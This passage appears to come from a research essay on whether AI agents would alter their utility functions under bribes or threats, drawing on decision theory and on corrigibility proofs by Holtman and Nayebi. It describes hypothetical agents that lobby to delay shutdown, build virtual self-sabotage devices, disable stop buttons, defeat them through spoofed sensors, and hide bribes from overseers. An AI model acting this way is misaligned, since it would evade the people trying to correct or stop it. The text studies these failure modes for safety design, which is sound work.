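Before changing its utility function, the agent could build another machine that has U0. Suppose this leaves the machine enough time and wire to make 90 paperclips, whereas the agent could have made 100 itself.

| | Paperclips |
|---|---|
| Keep U0 | 100 |
| Change without a helper | 150 |
| Build a helper, then change | 240 |

The helper reduces the conduct loss from 100 paperclips to 10, so any reward above 10 is now enough to bribe the agent. The bribe achieves less, though, because a machine with U0 is still making paperclips. Bostrom's remark that a program need not care about any particular copy of itself applies here. But the agent must make sure that its successor, which may want the same wire, won't dismantle the helper.

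To defeat this plan, the device would have to look for other machines as well as inspect the agent. It would therefore need a definition of a helper, which Holtman found hard to give when studying how to make an agent build only sub-agents that people can stop, a related problem. In Holtman's example, once someone presses a button, the agent's reward function penalises new petrol cars, so the agent has a reason to stop a sub-agent that builds them. The function does not count engines, so it gives the agent no reason to stop a sub-agent that builds only petrol engines. Holtman also imagines that the agent founded and subsidises a hobby club where people build engines for fun. It is unclear whether the agent should disband the club when someone presses the button. A paperclip maker could likewise leave behind an automated wire factory or a society of paperclip enthusiasts, neither of which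 contains a copy of U0.

The device might avoid having to determine who built what by counting paperclips. If it subtracted one paperclip from the reward for each one anyone made after the change, the agent with a helper would get 60 from the device and 90 from the helper. The total would still be 150, so the agent would gain nothing from the helper.

The device could instead make the same offer to every machine that holds U0, including the helper. But if it gave each of them 150 paperclips, the agent would have a reason to build as many helpers as possible.

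### How likely are such environments?

We cannot infer from an existence proof how often an agent will meet the environment it describes. Swapping A and B in the construction gives a device that rewards the agent for *keeping* U0. Suppose a paperclip maker thinks it equally likely that a device will deliver 150 paperclips for changing U0 or for keeping it. Keeping U0 yields 100 + 0.5 × 150 = 175 paperclips on average, and changing it yields 0.5 × 150 = 75. The expected reward from the device is the same either way, so the agent does better by keeping U0 and avoiding the conduct loss of 100 paperclips.

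People make a similar reply to Pascal's wager, which says that it is rational to act as if God exists because the possible reward is so large. They say that a god who rewards disbelief is just as easy to imagine. To justify changing its utility function, the agent needs evidence that one device is much more likely than the other. With these numbers, the difference in probability has to exceed two thirds, as before.

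The evidence would come mostly from what others want. People who reward a change usually want a particular one. The programmers of the paperclip machine would like it to care about them, but they would have no reason to reward it for switching to thumbtacks. If it already cared about them, they would want it to stay as it was. So a utility function that threatens powerful neighbours is much more likely than one that serves them to be in an environment that rewards replacing it, though the existence proof applies to both.

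It is harder to explain why there would be a device that rewards any agent for changing its utility function, whatever that function is. An experimenter might build one to see what happens. Even the hyper-competitive environment of Miller and colleagues does not reward every agent for changing, because an agent that already had the utility function best suited to survival would have reason to keep it.

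Building a simple device to read an agent's utility function may not be the main obstacle. Holtman considers a sensor that detects which reward function is in the agent's memory and triggers a mechanism that slows down car production, and notes that the agent might build this itself. As a defence, Holtman suggests shielding the agent's computer and surrounding it with noise generators so that no outside sensor could read the function. This works in Holtman's case because the functions the sensor would have to tell apart lead to the same actions once the button has been pressed. If two functions lead to different actions, an observer can learn something about which one the agent holds by watching what it does. An agent that changed its function for a reward would also want the new function to be readable despite the shield.

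An agent far stronger than any other has little reason to change its utility function now, but it may not be sure that it will stay the strongest. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent that quickly came to dominate the solar system might expect to meet its equals elsewhere in the universe, and might consider what they would infer about its utility function from how it had treated life on Earth.

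The small, visible distortions that Heifetz and colleagues studied are a better guide to ordinary circumstances than the existence proof, because they can benefit an agent without any special device to reward them. An agent whose goals are visible to others may therefore often have reason to adjust its utility function slightly, but it would usually need a much larger reward or threat to replace the whole function.

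## Whether the new utility function is rational to hold

A briber's payment can make it worthwhile by U0 for a paperclip maker to become a thumbtack maker. But the payment is only a reason to acquire the new goal, and it doesn't make thumbtacks any more valuable by U0. Philosophers disagree about whether a good reason to acquire a goal, an intention or a disposition is also a reason to act on it. Most of their examples concern people, who can't rewrite themselves at will.

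### Two puzzles about intentions

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention. If you pass, the money will be in your account by morning, and you are free to change your mind and not drink. Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness.

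| | Value to you |
|---|---|
| Never intend to drink | $0 |
| Intend to drink, and drink | $990,000 |
| Intend to drink, then change your mind | $1,000,000 |

You can't plan to change your mind, because then you wouldn't intend to drink, and the scanner would detect that. But it is also hard to intend to drink and go through with it, because by the afternoon you will already know whether you have the money, and drinking will only make you ill. You have an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, but Kavka argues that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. Since you have no reason to drink it, you can't produce the intention at midnight by willpower.

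The contract rules out tricks such as paying a hypnotist to implant the intention, or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink. An agent that can rewrite itself could try another trick, which is to install a utility function that values drinking the toxin at more than $10,000. Its successor would really intend to drink, and would do so. The response gain would be $1 million and the conduct loss $10,000. (The billionaire might reasonably object that this is no different from hypnosis.)

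The puzzle grew out of Kavka's earlier work on nuclear deterrence. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) considers a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, since its enemy would probably discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention to do something wrong. But an agent that is both rational and good can't form this intention, because it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. So it might be right for a good agent to corrupt itself, for instance through re-education that makes it care more about revenge than about innocent lives.

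This self-corruption is a change of utility function, and Kavka compares it to delegation. A defender can make its threat believable by handing control to a vengeful person or an automatic machine, and if neither is available, it can turn its own future self into the avenger. In a footnote, Kavka credits Donald Regan with a more direct argument for the same conclusion, in which a villain threatens to kill many hostages unless a good man corrupts himself. This villain resembles the one with the neuroscanner in Miller and colleagues' example.

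The philosopher Thomas Nagel had argued that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity is incoherent, since someone who acts justifiably keeps their integrity. Kavka replies that people can lose their virtue without doing anything wrong at the time, by starting a process they expect to make them worse later. Conversely, it might be wrong for a nation to reform if it is already vengeful enough to deter its enemies.

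### Parfit against Gauthier

Kavka judges the intention and the act separately. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, groups the philosopher David Lewis with Kavka, but agrees with the philosopher David Gauthier that if a threat is justified, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

Parfit also separates the two judgments. He holds that the man who takes a drug to defeat an armed robber is rational to take it but acts irrationally under its influence, so it can be rational to make oneself irrational. A review of *Reasons and Persons* in the New York Review of Books recounts another example from the book. A young woman wants so badly to become a good writer that she works herself to exhaustion and can no longer write. She might have done better by her own aims if she had been disposed to stop writing for a while, though this might look irrational. The reviewer adds that such examples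 don't by themselves show that a theory of rationality is mistaken.

Gauthier wanted to derive a reason to be moral from self-interest alone. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument of Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) in two steps. First, it is rational to become disposed to behave morally towards people with the same disposition, because this brings the highest utility one can get in practice. Second, it is then rational to act on the disposition, even when breaking one's word would bring more utility. Stephen Darwall points out that the second step is a strong claim, because Gauthier argues that people do better if they accept a theory that tells them to keep their word in such cases, and infers from this that the theory is correct.

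In *Bombs and Coconuts*, Parfit objects to this inference. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that people can't fake a disposition because others would see through them. They might then be better off if they were actually disposed to fulfil their threats and ignore other people's, but this would not show that it is rational to act on these dispositions. If Gauthier's inference were valid, it would be rational for someone disposed to ignore threats to ignore one even when he knew that doing so would get him killed.

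#### Gauthier's revised test

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) replies to an imagined opponent, who he says might be Parfit, who compares acts to beliefs. If someone pays you to believe a falsehood, you may have good reason to acquire the belief, but it is still false. Similarly, you may benefit from becoming someone who drinks the toxin, although drinking it is irrational. Gauthier denies that acts have a standard like truth, independent of how people reason. He thinks a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting the promises it makes possible as well as the acts it recommends. An act is rational if such deliberation supports it.

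By this standard you should drink the toxin. Gauthier notes that you would gladly spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth set to deliver the toxin in the morning, if this would convince the billionaire. Making up your mind to drink gets you the same million with less trouble. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

Critics of Gauthier's earlier argument had pointed out that the best disposition can change, since before midnight it is best to be disposed to drink, but by the afternoon it no longer is. Gauthier considers a similar reply, that the weight of a reason can vary over time. He answers that if you know tonight which reason will weigh most with you tomorrow, you can't sincerely promise to act against it, so someone who expects to reconsider can't get the million.

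Gauthier adds a test for whether a promise is worth keeping. An agent should keep a promise if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made any promise. In the earlier game with Alice, an agent that promises her a reward gets 7 if it pays her and 10 if it breaks its word, but would have got 2 without the promise. It should pay, because 7 is more than 2. It should pay even if a smaller reward would have satisfied her, because people would not trust an agent that broke every promise it later found too generous.

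Threats fail the test. If the agent threatens Alice and she is mean anyway, punishing her leaves it with 1, but it would have had 2 without making the threat. So it would be irrational to punish her, and a rational agent that knows this can't sincerely threaten her. Gauthier had for years defended nuclear deterrence as rational, and here he withdraws that defence.

An agent that follows Gauthier's rule can therefore get the 7 without changing its utility function. To get the 10 that a successful threat would bring, it would still need a new function that penalizes failing to carry out the threat. The threat would be worth more than the promise if Alice gave in more than two thirds of the time.

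Gauthier softens this result by applying the test to whole policies. Suppose the agent threatens ten people like Alice, and nine give in. It gets 90 from them and 1 from punishing the tenth, for a total of 91, compared with 20 if it had threatened no one. So punishing the tenth is rational as part of the policy. But if the punishment brings the agent less than −70, the policy leaves it worse off than making no threats. Gauthier therefore excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would be disastrous for the person who carries them out. This rules out the fatal kind of threat in Parfit's example, provided that no other benefit of the policy could make up for dying.

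#### Changing the aim instead

In a later reply to *Assure and Threaten*, MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's changed rule fails and that an agent must first revise its aim. An agent that can rewrite its utility function can do this directly. A successor that values drinking the toxin maximises its utility by drinking it, so no unusual theory of rationality is needed to justify the act.

Unlike Parfit's drugged man, who acts against what he wants, the successor acts competently on its new wants. If rationality consists in maximising expected utility, nothing about it is irrational. Parfit and Gauthier disagree about how an agent with a fixed aim should act. But if the aim has changed, Parfit's account also implies that the successor should act on U1, at least if its reasons come from its aims.

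### The demon and the saucer of mud

The successor's goal may still not be worth having. In a 2000 book review, the philosopher Roger Crisp imagined an evil demon that will inflict severe pain on you unless you desire a saucer of mud. The threat seems to give you a reason to desire the mud, even though there is nothing good about the mud itself.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *The Strike of the Demon* (2004), discuss cases like this as a problem for a popular theory of value, according to which a thing is valuable if there are reasons to favour it. If the demon's threat counts as such a reason, the theory implies that the mud is valuable. To avoid this, the theory must exclude reasons of the wrong kind, and they call the difficulty of doing so the "wrong kind of reasons" problem.

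A reason to want to have a desire seems also to be a reason for the desire itself. A defender of the theory could deny this and say that the threat gives you only a reason to want to have the desire. But if you have good reason to want to desire mud, it is odd to say that you have no reason to desire mud.

Parfit later distinguished object-given reasons for a desire, which come from facts about what one wants, such as the taste of a peach, from state-given reasons, which come from facts about having the desire, such as the demon's threat. He came to think that supposed state-given reasons are better described as reasons to want to have the desire, and to bring it about if one can. On this view, you should make yourself want the mud if you can, even though the threat doesn't make the mud worth wanting.

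The bribes and threats described so far give an agent with U0 only a state-given reason to adopt U1. Whether the agent also has object-given reasons depends on where reasons come from. Parfit's *Rationality and Reasons* (2001) contrasts theories on which all practical reasons come from our desires or aims with theories on which they come from facts about what is good or worth achieving. The agent in the preservation argument fits the first kind of theory, because it has no standard except its utility function. Thumbtacks are worthless according to U0 and are what matters according to U1, and neither function can be used to show that the other is mistaken. Someone who accepts the second kind of theory could say that neither paperclips nor thumbtacks are worth wanting.

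The distinction also matters in practice, because a state-given reason can disappear while the desire remains. Suppose the demon will stay for only one day. Measured by U0, the pain would be a loss of 100, and a successor that desires mud would lose 1 a day by collecting it. If the successor lasts a thousand days, the desire prevents a loss of 100 but causes a loss of 1,000. The successor won't give up the desire when the demon leaves, because by then it values mud. A realistic agent would foresee this and refuse to adopt the desire, unless it could install one that lapses when the demon goes.

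### A better rule instead of a new goal

An agent with U0 would avoid this problem if it could satisfy others by following a rule, since it could stop following it when the rule no longer applied. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes such a rule and lists Gauthier's 1994 paper among the rule's forerunners.

They illustrate this with another of Parfit's cases, in which an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to the city if it will pay her $1,000 when they arrive, and she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad as losing $1 million. Causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, tells the agent to choose the act that causes the best results. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying, so it won't pay. The driver will probably detect this and leave it in the desert.

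An agent following functional decision theory treats its choice as the output of a procedure that other people may be able to predict, and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. If the output is to pay, the driver will probably predict this and stop, so the agent pays, even though it is already safe. If the driver is wrong 1% of the time about payers and non-payers alike, an agent that pays loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and an agent that doesn't loses $990,000.

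The causal agent could do equally well by giving itself a visible penalty of more than $1,000 for not paying. But it would have to do this before meeting the driver, and would need a new penalty for each kind of bargain it might face. Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents who follow their theory don't need to prepare this way, because they always act as they would have committed themselves to act.

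The rule also applies to blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1 million each, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. A causal agent pays because the program is already running by then, so the blackmailer targets it. A functional agent refuses, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly leaves it alone. If she wrongly starts the program against such an agent 0.09% of the time, refusing loses $900 on average, which is better than paying $1,000 every time. With an error rate above 0.1%, the agent would do better to pay.

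The theory requires the agent to imagine its own procedure giving an output it does not actually give, which is like imagining that a sum has a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a serious gap in the theory is the lack of a satisfactory general account of how to do this. They note, though, that people often manage to reason about mathematical claims that turn out to be false.

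The rule must be visible to others, as a new utility function must be. If Alice can read the agent's stored utility function but not its decision rule, she will see U0 and may expect the agent to break its promise. The agent would have to show her both, or build a record of keeping its word. The functional agent in the city still hands over $1,000, just as the successor with the penalty would, but it has no new goal that could lead it to choose badly later.

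According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent that uses causal decision theory would choose to modify itself to stop using it in future dilemmas. An agent can therefore have good reason to change how it makes decisions without changing its goals. The preservation argument is about goals, so this kind of change is not a counterexample to it.

### When others punish the function itself

If a device reads an agent's stored utility function and gives a reward only if U0 is gone, no decision rule lets the agent keep U0 and still collect the reward. The demon case is similar, because the demon requires the agent to desire mud, and a habit of collecting it would not be enough.

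Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the corresponding problem for decision theories. They accept that someone could punish agents for using a particular decision procedure, and that "no decision theory is safe" from this, but they don't think such cases are good tests. A predictor could reward agents for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a sensible way to decide. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. As far as they know, functional decision theory never does worse than its rivals in a fair problem.

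Their main example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take just a closed box, or both that box and a clear one that holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind, and nothing otherwise. Defenders of causal decision theory complain that rational agents take both boxes and the problem punishes them for it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the problem is fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent will take, not to how it reasons. They would agree that the predictor was unfair if she instead scanned the agent's brain and punished the agent for following causal decision theory.

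By this definition, the problems involving the driver, the blackmailer and Newcomb's predictor are all fair, although they can violate modification independence. For example, if an agent installs a successor that will pay the driver, the driver responds differently before the successor has done anything. A better decision rule can make it unnecessary to install that successor.

Calling the device that reads U0 unfair is a good defence of a decision theory, but it gives the agent no reason to turn down the reward. If the organisers of a race trip everyone in a red shirt, the result is a poor measure of who runs fastest, but a runner who hears about it beforehand should still change shirts. If giving up U0 brings a paperclip maker one extra paperclip and changes nothing else, functional decision theory itself recommends installing U1, because that is the best output for the agent's decision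 procedure. Causal decision theory also recommends this, because the rewriting causes the extra paperclip.

The device also may not be unfair to an agent that can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an agent's actions, which it controls, from its procedure, which it may not control. But rewriting U0 before noon is an action. If a paperclip maker knows about the device, the outcome depends on what it does, as in a fair problem. The unfairness appears when we compare agents, since a thumbtack maker can pass the test by doing nothing all morning, while a paperclip maker that does nothing fails.

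A villain who reads the function may be easier to deal with than the device if he chooses his victims by predicting who will give in. As in the earlier example, an agent known to refuse may face so few threats that it does better on average. A functional agent would take this into account and refuse to change, even at gunpoint. If the villain would threaten it just as often whatever it did, refusing would not deter him, and an agent following the same rule would give up U0.

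## What a proof about a safety layer must assume

The agent in the car factory traded its correction term for six petrol cars. In the same paper, Holtman proves that an agent of this design is corrigible. The two results are compatible because the proof applies only to worlds where keeping the reward function is always among the agent's best options, and the Bribal Cat's offer makes changing it the better option. Any proof about a safety layer that is part of the utility function needs a condition of this kind, and later proofs differ mainly in where they put it.

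### How the correction term works

Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky set out five requirements for corrigibility in 2015. An agent with a stop button should stop when somebody presses it, neither prevent nor cause the press, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise do its normal job. None of the designs they considered met all five requirements.

Their model kept the reward function outside the world, where nothing could alter it, so an agent had no reason to protect it. Holtman thinks this partly explains why their design showed no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Holtman's own model splits the state of the world into r, the reward function in the agent's memory, and x, everything else. At each step the agent maximises whatever function it finds in memory. Its own action or some outside process may replace that function before the next step.

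The full reward function, R, combines two simpler ones. R_N scores petrol cars at 2 points and applies until people press the button. R_S scores them at −2 and applies afterwards. In the step right after the press, the agent also receives a one-off correction:

f(x) = V(R_N, R_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x)

Here V(A, Bx) is the discounted reward, as scored by A, that an agent with B in its memory can expect from state x onwards. The first term adds what the agent would have earned by continuing with R_N for ever, and the second subtracts what it can still earn under R_S.

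Suppose that when the button is pressed, the factory could have earned another 100 points from petrol cars and can still earn 60 from electric ones.

| Correction | Expected reward after a press | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | It lobbies to delay the press |
| First term only | 60 + 100 = 160 | It lobbies to bring the press forward |
| Both terms | 60 + 100 − 60 = 100 | It is indifferent |

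Indifference has side effects. Before the press, the agent plans as if it would build petrol cars for ever. In one simulation, it interrupts production just before the press to improve the petrol line, and never uses the improvement. In another, its electric line will break down in step 10 unless the agent gives up one car in step 3 to save it. The agent keeps the car, and after the breakdown it has nothing useful to do. Holtman fixes the second problem with a 10,000-point penalty that applies whenever an agent with R_S would be unable to earn a minimum number of points. (In the proof, R_N includes this penalty.)

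An indifferent agent would also be willing to disable the button for a very small gain, such as a 1% rise in car production for a single step. Holtman relies on the button's physical design to make such interference require a lot of resources.

### Three constraints and a proof

The proof uses three constraints. In the table, π(rx) is the action that an agent with function r chooses in state x, and p(rx, a, sy) is the probability that action a leads from state rx to state sy. K(x) is the set of actions that are certain to leave the function in memory unchanged.

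| Constraint | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | π(rx) ∈ K(x) for every x, where r is R, R_N or R_S | An agent with any of the three functions always has, and picks, a best action that leaves the function untouched |
| C2 | F(rx, ry) = F(r′x, r′y), where F, r and r′ are any of the three | Rewards do not depend on which of the functions is in memory |
| C3 | p(rx, a, ry) = p(r′x, a, r′y), where r and r′ are any of the three | The physics of the world is blind to which of the functions is in memory |

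The proof starts after the press and works backwards:

1. An agent with R, R_N or R_S never loses it, so it can leave every future with a different function out of its calculations. *This uses C1.*
2. Once the press is in the past, R gives the same rewards as R_S. Each action has the same results as it would for an agent with R_S, and those results earn the same rewards. The two agents' calculations match term by term, so they act alike. *This uses C3 and C2.*
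3. In the step right after the press, R also includes the correction. Its size depends only on the state at that moment and not on what the agent does next, so it cannot affect the agent's choice. The agent again acts like one with R_S. *This uses C3 and C2.*
4. At that point, the agent expects what it will really earn under R_S, plus V(R_N, R_N x), minus V(R_S, R_S x). The first and last amounts are equal, which leaves V(R_N, R_N x). *This uses C3 and C2.*
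5. Before the press, the agent therefore expects as much from a press as an agent with R_N expects from carrying on. The steps leading up to the press also match, so the agent acts exactly like one with R_N. *This uses C3 and C2.*

So the agent does its normal job until the press and changes over immediately afterwards, and it gains nothing by changing the date.

### Does C1 assume what we wanted to prove?

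C1 contains two requirements, and Holtman imagines two creatures that each break one. The Unstoppable Weasel enters the agent's computer and chews the wiring, which scrambles the reward function whatever the agent does. K(x) is then empty because no action keeps the function intact. The Bribal Cat offers the agent a bribe of six cars. The agent can keep its function by refusing, but refusing is no longer a best action.

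Holtman concludes from the two creatures that no design is corrigible in every possible universe. The Weasel is enough to establish this, but the Cat alone would not be, because some utility functions are immune to bribes.

C1, read literally, excludes much more than weasels. An action belongs to K(x) only if the chance of losing the function is exactly zero, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance that a stray particle flips the wrong bit would violate the constraint, and no real computer meets that standard. Designers need a result that weakens gradually as the chance of a loss rises. Holtman suggests trying to prove that the agent behaves correctly until it fails to protect its function, but leaves the mathematics as an open problem.

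The stop-button result does not follow from preservation (C1) alone, because an agent without the correction term could satisfy C1 and still lobby to delay the button press. But one of the five requirements is that successors obey the button, and an agent that rewrites itself becomes its own successor. The proof assumes, without proving it, that the agent will never remove the button from its utility function.

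Holtman argues separately that the agent has an incentive to keep R_S. The argument compares two actions that produce the same number of cars, one of which also alters R_S. Judged by the original R_S, the altered successor would do worse after a press, so the agent prefers the action that leaves R_S unchanged if there is any chance of a press. However, Holtman stipulates that the two actions have exactly the same effects on the rest of the world. This is again modification independence, which sets the response gain to zero, so the argument supports C1 only where nobody rewards the change.

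Holtman thinks that some version of C1 is unavoidable, and that whether it holds in practice will depend partly on how robustly people build the agent and partly on the society around it.

### When others can read the function

C3 is narrower than modification independence because it concerns only the differences between R, R_N and R_S. But people who can read the agent's code might care about those differences, since R includes a stop button and R_N does not.

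Suppose inspectors try to favour corrigible agents by closing any factory whose agent has R_N in memory. A factory whose agent has R stays open, and that agent can earn 100 points if nobody presses the button. If somebody does press it, the first term of the correction should give the agent 100 points. But that term is the expected reward of an agent with R_N in memory, and it is zero because the inspectors would close that agent's factory. The agent with R therefore gets 60 + 0 − 60 = 0 if the button is pressed, so it has a strong reason to prevent the press.

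Holtman discovered a different problem after finding no way to complete the proof without C3. The agent could build a device that reads its memory and sabotages electric car production if it finds R_S there. The device never goes off, because the real agent has R in memory. But the second term of the correction describes an agent with R_S in memory, which would set the device off. If the sabotage cut that term from 60 points to 10, the real agent would expect 60 + 100 − 10 = 150 after a press instead of 100.

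Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. In simulations, the agent builds the device when it can and lobbies for an earlier press so that it collects the bonus sooner. The shielding described earlier would make the device useless, but an agent with a flawed understanding of physics might still build one, because the bonus depends only on what the agent believes the device would do.

An appendix to the paper removes the need for C3 by changing the correction. Both terms now describe an agent that has R in memory but acts on R_N in the first term and on R_S in the second. Because the memory contains R in every case, the sabotage device can no longer distinguish the cases, and the inspectors in the example would leave the factory open, so the first term is 100 again. The proof for this version doesn't need C2 either, but it still needs a form of C1, which requires that the real agent and both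 imaginary ones always have, and pick, a best action that leaves R in memory.

The improved design can therefore handle people who read the agent's utility function and respond to it, as long as they don't change the function themselves or make it worthwhile for the agent to change it.

### How much does the proof show?

After reading about six pages of the paper, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected in an online discussion to the claim that its safety layer makes arbitrarily advanced agents corrigible. He wrote that if the layer really stopped any agent from resisting shutdown, it would be an absolute breakthrough. But he suspected that "corrigible" meant only that the agent satisfied a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behaviour in some situations.

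Holtman replied that this was broadly correct. The paper proves six properties under stated conditions. Five are from 2015, and the sixth is about keeping the equipment needed after a press. The abstract limits the claim to non-hostile universes. Holtman said nobody could offer a guarantee for all circumstances, but the layer could make failures less likely.

A later paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), illustrates Turner's distinction between the formal property and the ordinary idea with a factory whose agent meets the formal requirements and still lobbies. In this version, people can upload a new reward function. If they see the agent ignore an upload and keep building petrol cars, they will attack the factory and disable the petrol line.

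The real agent would obey the upload, but until the upload happens, it acts exactly like an agent that will keep its present utility function forever. That hypothetical agent would ignore the upload and suffer the attack, so it has a reason to lobby to delay both, and the real agent does the same lobbying. This happens only when the agent has a moderate amount of lobbying power, not when it has very little or a great deal.

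Turner also asked how an agent would distinguish people pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman answered that any press should stop the agent, because an occasional accidental stop is better than relying on the agent to judge the cause. This rule handles accidental presses, but not presses that the agent fails to register. The proof assumes that the agent's sensors work correctly, so an attacker could defeat the button by feeding them false signals, without changing the reward function.

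In another discussion, a researcher doubted that designers who train a model could control its utility function precisely enough to include such a layer. Holtman preferred to add the layer after training, but did not know whether or how this could work for a neural network.

### Later proofs

The uploading design has a fixed "container" reward function, which refers to a "payload" function that people can replace at any time. Each upload triggers a correction equal to the reward the agent could have expected under the old payload minus the reward it can expect under the new one. Without the correction, the agent might manipulate people into uploading a payload that gave it an enormous reward at every step.

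Holtman proves that this agent always acts as if its present payload would never change, and that it is indifferent to who or what controls later uploads. The second result requires a shielding condition similar to C3, under which the payload in memory affects the rest of the world only through what the agent does. Neither result comes with a condition like the earlier C1, because the model keeps the container function fixed, so nobody in the model can buy or overwrite it. The result looks stronger than the earlier one, but Holtman still lists attack, bribery and blackmail among the remaining concerns.

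From the moment people switch it on, a learning version of the agent is indifferent to who controls the uploads, even if the real world violates the shielding condition. This is because the agent ignores the payload in its memory when it predicts the rest of the world. It resembles the agent that kept U0 because it wrongly believed nobody would reward a change. Both guarantees hold given the agent's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

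Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to make corrigibility more valuable to the agent than anything else it could get. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms, with the largest weight on the first:

1. *Deference* is +1 if the agent waits for approval before acting, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. *Switch access* is a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
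3. *Truthfulness* is +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact* is a penalty for changing various features of the world, including the agent's own five terms and their weights.
5. *Task reward* is the agent's ordinary goal, with a value between −B and B.

For example, let B be 10 and the weights 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1. If the agent acts without approval, it loses 2 × 43 = 86 points on deference. It could gain at most 44 on truthfulness, 21 on low impact and 20 on the task, a total of 85. It gains nothing on the second term, because acting without approval includes disabling the switch. The agent therefore waits. The Bribal Cat could not change this by offering more cars, because the value of the task has a limit.

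The design gives much less protection against force. The low-impact term compares the results of the agent's action with what would have happened if it had done nothing, and penalises any difference. If a hacker is about to overwrite the agent's values, doing nothing would let that happen, so the term by itself would penalise the agent for stopping the hacker. This penalty is desirable if the agent's designers are the ones changing its values, but the formula does not distinguish them from hackers.

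Nayebi suggests that designers could hard-wire the five terms, and separately considers what happens if a hacker overwrites them. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For instance, a hacker could install a program that disables the switch once some long calculation ends, and there is no general way to tell whether a calculation will end. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but a program that waited one step longer would pass the check.

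Nayebi also extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and make small errors in learning and planning. As the 2026 workshop version states the theorem, it has a demanding condition. Let γ be the discount factor and α₁ to α₅ the weights. Three safety margins must each exceed

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ).

One of these margins is always smaller than α₄, while the sum in brackets is larger than 4α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which requires γ < 1/9. Such an agent gives each step less than a ninth of the weight of the one before, whereas the agents in Holtman's simulations give it nine tenths. An agent that gives the future so little weight would probably have little reason to resist being switched off.

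Nayebi also shows that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in a class of environments that let the agent rewire its rewards to a high constant. This need not contradict Holtman's proof, because the two results assume different agents. Nayebi's agent counts the rewired rewards at their new value, like the hedonistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues, while Holtman's agent judges the rewiring by the function it had beforehand.

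### What designers can do about the assumption

Designers could make C1 approximately true by guarding the agent's computer and limiting who can communicate with it. This might suit an agent that runs a closed factory, but an agent that negotiates has to hear offers, and it may have to reveal its utility function to win trust. The designers would also rely on predictions about everyone who might ever reach the agent.

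Another approach is to penalise every change. As with Holtman's 10,000-point penalty, outsiders must then offer more to bribe the agent, but they can extort it more easily. A designer who knows roughly what outsiders can do could choose a smaller penalty.

#### A conditional guarantee

By the test for a change, an agent keeps U0 if, for every other function it could adopt, the response gain is smaller than the conduct loss. Suppose outsiders can give the agent at most 40 petrol cars for changing and destroy at most 60 if it refuses. The response gain is then at most 100 cars. The conduct loss from removing the correction term is about five cars, so the agent might remove it. A penalty for removal worth more than 95 cars, or 190 points, would prevent this.

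With a penalty of just over 190 points, the agent would lose about 200 points if an attacker deleted the correction term. It would give an attacker two cars, worth 4 points, only if this reduced the risk of deletion by about 2 percentage points. With the 10,000-point penalty, a reduction of 0.04 percentage points was enough. So a penalty that matches the likely pressure leaves the agent less exposed to weak threats than a much larger one.

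Without a penalty, the guarantee cannot cover every small change. In the model of Heifetz and colleagues, a slight change can bring a response gain that exceeds its conduct loss. But a weaker result still holds. If the response gain never exceeds some amount G, the agent will never accept a change with a conduct loss above G. Designers may then be able to say how badly the successor could behave by the standard of U0, even if they can't predict its utility function.

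This limit covers only one change, because the successor judges the next offer by U1. A series of changes could go much further unless each successor kept a suitable penalty. Someone also has to estimate G, and the agent will act on its own estimate, so a false promise it believes can be as effective as a real one.

The limit is also measured in U0, and a change with a small conduct loss can still be dangerous for people, as in the Cat's bargain. Designers therefore need to make changes that endanger people a large loss for the agent too. Nayebi's weights do this for deference, so the agent would not give it up for any amount of task reward.

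#### Planning for failure

No penalty or ranking of goals can stop the Weasel, because the agent loses its function whatever it prefers. Holtman suggests rewarding the agent for raising an alarm when it expects its successor to lose the reward function. Even without this reward, an agent would probably call for help if that made an attack less likely to succeed. But an agent that wants the Cat's six cars has no reason to report the bribe if people would then block it, so the reward for raising the alarm would have to be worth more to the agent than the deal.

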